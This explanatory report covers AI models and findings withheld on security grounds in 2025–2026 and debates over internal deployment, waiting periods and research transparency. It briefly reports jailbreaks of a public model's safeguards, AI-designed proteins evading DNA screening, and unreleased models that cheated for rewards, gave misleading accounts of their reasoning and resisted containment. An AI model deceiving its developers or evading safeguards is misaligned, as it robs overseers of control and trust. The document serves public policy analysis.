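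## Models and findings withheld on security grounds, 2025–2026

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, it had little evidence that anyone would do serious harm with the model. Researchers and companies that withheld work on security grounds in 2025 and 2026 usually had firmer evidence, and they could name people who needed time to prepare. They restricted models that find software flaws, methods of attacking the cryptography that protects the internet, and data about DNA screening. By June 2026 the US government was taking part in some of these decisions.

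### Proteins that slipped past DNA screening

Laboratories can order custom DNA from manufacturers, many of which use software to compare each order with the genes of known toxins and viruses. Researchers at Microsoft suspected that AI protein-design tools could defeat this screening by "paraphrasing" a dangerous protein, changing its sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but the protein might still work.

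In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested nucleic acid screening software against AI-generated protein designs. According to Microsoft's summary of the study, thousands of the designs got through. The team then helped the software's makers improve it. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. The designs were only computer predictions, so it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality.

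The researchers closely followed the custom of responsible disclosure by warning people who could fix the problem before publishing. They left out of the paper some data that could still help an attacker after the fix. An outside non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, releases that data to applicants it has vetted. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's research partners itself, and a company with a reputation to protect has more reason than an outside body to turn away critics.

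Withholding the study's data does not address two limits of screening. The first is that screening helps only where it is used. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, points out that screening is voluntary and that some companies sell benchtop machines that can make a protein directly from an AI's design. The second is that the software looks for known proteins of concern, according to an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, who said that predicting dangerous proteins nobody has made yet will be a significant challenge.

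### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. It gave the model to people who defend important software, under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing*. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

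The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* contrasts Anthropic's evidence with OpenAI's in 2019. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In a test using flaws in the Firefox browser, the model turned them into working attacks 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

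Most of these figures came from Anthropic, but software maintainers had independently noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was now spending hours a day on such reports. Both men were describing a general trend, not Mythos Preview. Their accounts make Anthropic's alarm more believable but also suggest that other models were already becoming useful for the same work.

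Simon Willison, the programmer who had compared OpenAI's mission statements, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He expected the caution to be justified this time, but he wanted OpenAI involved because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. Anthropic had not given up all the revenue, since it planned to charge its partners once their credits ran out.

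By June, fixing flaws had become a bigger problem than finding them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, or about 200 each. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. To fix 10,000 flaws in six months, the partners would have to fix almost 1,700 a month, even if they found no more, and users would then have to install the fixes.

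### The public version and the government's order

Anthropic had planned to develop safeguards on a less capable model before releasing anything like Mythos Preview widely. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. About a week later it launched Claude Fable 5, a public model with Mythos-level abilities and safeguards that limited its help in risky areas. It offered a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners.

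Anthropic later said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. It must therefore have been testing them when it wrote that nobody had good enough safeguards. The last tests may have gone well, or Anthropic may have accepted a lower standard. It warned at the launch that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

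The public could use Fable 5 for only three days, Burns reports in *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5*. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

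Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reasons for the order. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to establish a transparent process for doing so.

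The argument about other models resembles the Brown students' defence of their GPT-2 copy. Either argument would excuse every developer if all of them used it. Outsiders had only Anthropic's description of the evidence, because the government's letter gave no details of the danger. By contrast, Anthropic had published examples when it restricted its own model in April.

The government later lifted the controls. By November Anthropic was selling the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public could use Fable 5.2, which had safeguards, and vetted security and biology researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had stopped withholding the whole model after about two months but still restricted the most dangerous uses.

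### OpenAI's vetted users and GPT-5.6

On 14 April 2026, about a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. The ordinary GPT-5.4 was already public, so OpenAI restricted only a version it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber model for vetted security pros* (2026) reports that this version could also help defenders examine finished programs for malicious code and flaws without the source code. OpenAI expanded its access programme to thousands of verified professionals, while Anthropic's covered 50 organisations, each of which could have many employees using the model.

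Willison (2026), who found OpenAI's announcement hard to follow, wrote that users could verify their identity with a photograph of a government document. This check doesn't show what applicants intend, but it makes them easier to trace if they abuse the model. OpenAI had started the programme in February, so it was not simply imitating Anthropic, although Willison called the new model OpenAI's "answer to Claude Mythos".

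The next restriction came at the US government's request. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that Sam Altman told employees on 24 June that the government wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. The government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request arose from discussions with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. Stan calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

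In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size and decided each step itself. It staged GPT-5.6's release by customer, and the government would approve the customers. OpenAI was responding to a request, but it had good reason to cooperate because the government had forced a competitor to switch off two models twelve days earlier.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

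*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the US government had said AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief technical officer of Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirming that the discovery was new and valid. This confirmation is stronger evidence than a company's word alone, though independent cryptographers could not examine the work.

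Defenders could act without knowing the methods. Post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, uses different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses did not affect the official US post-quantum standards. Both companies moved up their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up theirs.

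Anthropic had published other attacks on cryptography that year. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two, neither of which affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption. The most worrying of these attacks would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer. Anthropic seems to have published attacks that threatened no current system and withheld the ones that did, which is a clearer rule than OpenAI had for GPT-2.

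Defenders needed to know that older cryptography was weaker than they had thought, but adversaries could infer from even a careful announcement that there was something worth looking for. Silence has drawbacks too. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and complains that ten days of rumours had made the situation seem catastrophic. Knodel adds that a weakness in the underlying mathematics does not necessarily break the systems built on it.

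### Stopping the research itself

The companies may have paused research as well as withheld results. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had reportedly been waiting since October, and Google had almost stopped in November. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the government asked for a pause, but says it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

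On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA objected to this account. The agency said it was working with the companies to protect their research from foreign spies and was not trying to slow technological progress. It might have asked for a pause in one field without regarding that as slowing AI. Several news organisations had reported the request independently, though all relied on anonymous sources.

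Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who helped found modern cryptography, accepted secrecy about particular findings but opposed slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomed closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers, and called responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time. But Goldwasser argued that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, since nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without a commercial interest share her view.

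Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their joint statement and did not mention a pause. If Reuters' sources were right, both companies had already stopped the kind of research she wanted to continue. Citing her may have been a polite way to disagree with the NSA in public. But the next day, Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when".

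Goldwasser is probably right that a pause cannot keep adversaries ignorant forever, but it might still help if defenders gain more from the delay than they lose. Defenders can move away from weaknesses the companies have already found while the companies keep the details private. But a pause in research also leaves defenders unaware of weaknesses the companies haven't found, and an adversary who continues may find those first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks the pause might gain anything from a few months to a year or two. He adds that if stronger models keep arriving in the meantime, a lot of cryptography could break quickly once anyone resumes the work.

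Writing for the think tank ITIF, Castro (2026) argued in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The NSA was considering stricter measures, including security clearances for sensitive work in the AI industry and a right to see important findings first.

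By 8 December Anthropic had also barred its customers from using Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Grubbs (2026) quotes the new rule in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*. The safeguards applied even to vetted security professionals, and Anthropic admitted that they might block the design of new cryptography and related mathematics. It expected them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but those sessions could include much of what academic cryptographers want to do.

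Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, warned that such limits could give the NSA the control over academic research that it had sought for half a century. Under the voluntary scheme of the 1980s, the agency could only ask authors to change their papers, and John Gilmore got around it using only a computer network. A restriction on AI models may be harder to avoid, because if the best research depends on tools that three companies control, a government can influence that research before anyone writes a paper.

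### The cases beside GPT-2

| | GPT-2, 2019 | DNA screening, 2025 | Mythos Preview, 2026 | GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cryptography, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer withheld | Larger models, training code and data | Sensitive data | The whole model, except from selected defenders | A version with fewer refusals; then early access to GPT-5.6 | Methods, affected algorithms and exact dates |
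| Evidence of harm | Convincing text, but no clear case of misuse | Designs that passed real screening software | Thousands of real flaws and many working attacks | Mainly the demonstrated hacking skills of recent models | Confirmation by US and British agencies, with no public details |
| Who else held back | Six other developers, at least for a time | The software makers who worked on the fix | OpenAI, more narrowly | Anthropic | Google reportedly paused similar research |
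| The state's role | None | It encouraged screening but did not require it | None announced in April; an export order against later models in June | None announced in April; a request to approve GPT-5.6 customers in June | Advice on disclosure, and reportedly a request to pause |
| What defenders could do | Study the text and train detectors | Update the screening software | Find and fix flaws | Use the restricted models, if approved | Move to post-quantum cryptography |
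| How long it lasted | Nearly nine months | Continuing | About two months for the public; vetting continues for the least restricted version | Vetting continues for cyber models; GPT-5.6 had a preview period | Continuing in December 2026 |

Withholding was better justified in the later cases than with GPT-2 because defenders could do more with the time it gave them. The developers also had evidence from real software and real screening tools, not just a list of imagined abuses.

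The evidence is less impressive because outsiders could verify only part of it. They can confirm a software flaw once its maker has fixed it, and vetted scientists can request the screening data. The cryptography findings are potentially more serious than either, but the public has to trust companies and agencies that all have reasons to keep the details private. Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for GPT-4's size, because a method of attack has an obvious harmful use, but secrecy also makes exaggerated claims harder to expose.

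Similar restraint by rival developers is also hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their cyber models within days of each other, but OpenAI had already started its programme. In the cryptography case, two rivals issued a joint statement, which no pair of developers had done over GPT-2. But both had been consulting the same government, so their agreement is weak evidence that competitors would have chosen the same restraint on their own.

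### How long before others catch up

How much time is gained by withholding a model or finding depends on how far behind other developers are. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and once such a model matches a restricted one, people can download it and remove its safeguards. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind America's. Nic Carter, an investor whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected Chinese open-weight models to make the same cryptographic discoveries after 6 to 9 months. Mowshowitz guessed closer to 12.

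These estimates are informed guesses about general ability, and a model that is three months behind overall could be much further behind in one kind of mathematics. The differences between the estimates still matter. Suppose an American laboratory had found the cryptographic weaknesses by 1 October 2026, and a rival could find them as soon as its models caught up. A rival less than nine months behind could then find them before 30 June 2027, the date by which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish protecting their own systems.

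| Assumed lag | When the rival finds the weaknesses | Compared with the companies' deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 December 2026 | Six months before it |
| 6 months | 1 April 2027 | Three months before it |
| 9 months | 1 July 2027 | One day after it |
| 12 months | 1 October 2027 | Three months after it |

Only the longer estimates give the two companies enough time. Most other organisations have fewer engineers and will probably need longer. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later if they learn how to break the encryption, so changing systems in 2027 won't protect messages they have already stored.

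A pause in research also uses up the lead. Anthropic's pause had lasted about two months by early December, which is two-thirds of a 90-day lead but only a sixth of a 12-month one. If Anthropic had continued the research, it could have used that time to look for more weaknesses to warn people about.

Rivals may also shorten the gap through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The accused included DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

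Limiting access to a model's answers could lengthen a developer's lead considerably if its rivals make most of their progress by copying, but it gives the developer little extra time if they rely mostly on their own research.

Anthropic's second step with Mythos, the release of Fable 5, exposed the model to a much greater risk of copying than the first. Roughly 50 organisations could initially use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could watch them closely. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom could collect its answers for a competitor. Its safeguards should keep most answers about hacking from being collected. But Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came directly from its general ability to understand and change complicated software. A competitor that copied Fable's ordinary programming work might therefore acquire some of that skill without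 asking Fable to attack anything.

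## Whether withholding slows a race between labs, 2026

The full GPT-2 was of little use to OpenAI while the company withheld it in 2019, because a program that wrote plausible paragraphs could not help much in building GPT-3. By 2026 a company could withhold its best model from the public and still use it to help build the next one. Withholding a model may therefore prevent misuse by outsiders without slowing development.

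This complicates Bostrom's 2016 case for secrecy, which held that a leader with a comfortable margin could stop and work on safety without losing its lead. Keeping a model secret may widen that margin, but the leader can also use the model to go faster.

### What companies do with unreleased models

Researchers call this use of a company's own models internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on how to govern it, acknowledged that outsiders knew little about what companies were doing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release because it shapes which models the public gets later and how soon. It also warns that a company might avoid regulation by describing a working internal system as research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues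 (2026) want companies to report what their internal models can do and how they use, guard and govern them. Companies could give some of this information to regulators privately.

The best evidence on speed is METR's study of Anthropic, though the company cut it heavily. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

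Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, because faster researchers also need more computing power to test their ideas. In the formula he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling both doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by only about 46%. Even on his account, a company would probably slow down if it stopped using its newest models for research, but might not if it only stopped selling them.

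### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

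Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Another option was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders only products built with them, in fields such as science and mathematics.

That third option works better against some dangers than others. It keeps fraudsters from abusing a model because they can't reach it. But Mills's sources also described models that cheat to earn rewards in training and write misleading accounts of their own reasoning, and such a model can deceive its makers even if it is never sold. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, to unreleased models.

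OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. In these statements, neither company committed to stop using a particular model.

### Amodei's waiting period

Six days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a rule for internal use. He had called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he discussed recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Companies had done this in mundane ways for years, such as having models write code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that successor another, without any human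 understanding the process. Amodei thought this might soon be possible and that no company should do it.

He wanted a law that distinguished between the two. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. A fixed wait would spare officials from first having to agree on how dangerous a model is, although they would have to decide which models count as significantly more capable.

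Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, interpreted the gap between 14 days and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

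The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The first five figures below are medians from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The last is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable.

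| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
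| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement | 1 year |

These are forecasts about events nobody has seen, from people who want a much longer slowdown, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The predicted slowdowns are small because research continues during the wait. Suppose each new model lets a company work 25% faster than the last one did. If the company waits 14 days to use a new model, it does work in that time that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so it loses 2.8 days. Over six generations of models, it loses about 17 days. Postponing a single pretraining run causes even less delay if everyone carries on with other research.

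Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and objects that Amodei makes the longer wait depend on competitors accepting it too. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever rivals do. He calculates that six 14-day waits would gain 84 days, on the generous assumption that no progress occurs during them.

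Amodei would answer that stopping alone lets someone else take the lead, perhaps an authoritarian state. He also thinks one company's example can spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices, though this is his own account of his company's influence. A 14-day wait is short enough for competitors to copy, but it gains very little time even if they do.

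### Patel's amendment

On 2 December the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that the model should be public during the wait. Under the industry-wide rule in Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only once Fable, the version with safeguards, was also available.

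Patel's main reason is that building a successor is the most dangerous use of a model. If a company doesn't trust its monitoring enough to let customers use a model, he argues, it should trust that monitoring even less to catch a group of AI agents secretly tampering with the next model's training data.

He also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. Releasing a model means building safeguards and interfaces, dealing with lawyers, and training it for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps with AI research. Releases may also become unpopular as models take over more jobs. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing an estimate from a leaked investor letter that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If a company earns more by reaching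 superintelligence first than by serving customers now, it has little reason to spend effort on releases.

In the older debate, the worry was that publishing helped rivals. Patel would use release to slow the releasing company, which would have to finish the extra work before starting on its next model. He hopes the rule would also give companies practice at alignment, alert governments, and keep one company from gaining too much power in secret.

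His comparison works well for a model that its makers can't control, which was the main worry of the staff who spoke to Axios. It works less well for a model that is dangerous only when misused, such as one that does reliable research for a company's engineers but would also help a determined stranger design a pathogen. Keeping that model internal could be sensible, but Patel's rule would forbid the company from using it for research until it had safeguards against misuse by outsiders, even though its engineers don't pose that risk. The rule would also give a company in a hurry a new reason to release a model before the safeguards were ready.

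AdamYedidia, who found the essay very convincing overall, doubted that a trouble-free public period would show much about whether a model is safe for self-improvement. Patel's exception strengthens this doubt, because if the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, 90 days of public use will not show how the unrestricted version behaves when it does that research. The public could still discover more general faults, such as a tendency to lie about finished work.

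### Plan A and shared research

The AI Futures Project proposed a much more radical kind of openness in July 2026. Its *Plan A* is an arms-control agreement under which the United States and China would regulate advanced AI together, so that neither had to fear the other was cutting corners. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the plan's central idea: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." If one country disliked what it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban.

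Under the plan, anyone could see roughly whatever AI researchers could see, including training code and model designs, and could run roughly the same experiments. This would publish the methods that laboratories now guard most closely. Customers' data would stay secret even from the researchers, as would the model weights, so people could not download the finished models.

Ajeya Cotra of METR had just spent months asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their models. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a few people at METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed, and new considerations came up as soon as they could talk to others. Cotra thinks full transparency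 would let scientists find dangers they hadn't known to ask about, and would make it much harder for a company to give a model secret loyalties.

She also calls it "a very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and America would lose much of its lead over China. She expects the world to end up with something more limited, based on outside auditors.

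### Whether the leader still needs a margin

*Plan A* addresses Bostrom's worry about the leader's margin by having the rivals slow down together, so that none of them needs a lead to stop. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's position often made teams more reckless, but those teams had no way to make binding promises. The plan uses the same knowledge to check that promises are kept.

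Lifland adds that America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years he thinks researchers need to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei seems more hopeful that a domestic slowdown would suffice. If Amodei is right and the remaining safety work takes about a year, a lead is worth protecting, but on Lifland's estimate even a leader that kept its secrets perfectly would not have time to finish that work.

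Sharing training methods becomes dangerous if the agreement collapses, because a country cannot make its rival forget them. Parrack (2026) offers some reassurance in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. America would keep that advantage even if it shared every method. That advantage would matter less among American companies, which might end up almost level and free to race.

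Until there is an agreement, the case for secrecy remains strong. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argued in a personal capacity that laboratories should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligent model, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their own model going wrong. His advice fits *Plan A* as a first step, since America can't trade research for Chinese restraint if China has already stolen it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that it may be best to start with domestic rules, partly because slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy or steal.

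### What someone would have to check

Cotra thinks enforcement would be almost trivial under full transparency, because outsiders could see what a company was doing. Researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to report violations. But they could inspect only the work they knew about. A government that wanted to cheat would use undeclared computers, and it would know from the shared research exactly what to run on them.

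The waiting periods have the same weakness. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a delay on internal use requires independent auditors to verify how companies use their computing power, since a company could otherwise run the new model on unmonitored machines. Evaluators inside Anthropic might notice if the company broke its 14-day promise, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI was waiting too.

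The difference in computing power between countries makes checking harder. If America has nine times as much as China and hides a tenth of it, the hidden part equals 90% of everything China has. Before China could safely slow down, it would need inspectors who could find even a small hidden fraction of America's chips. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline wouldn't let either country count the other's chips.
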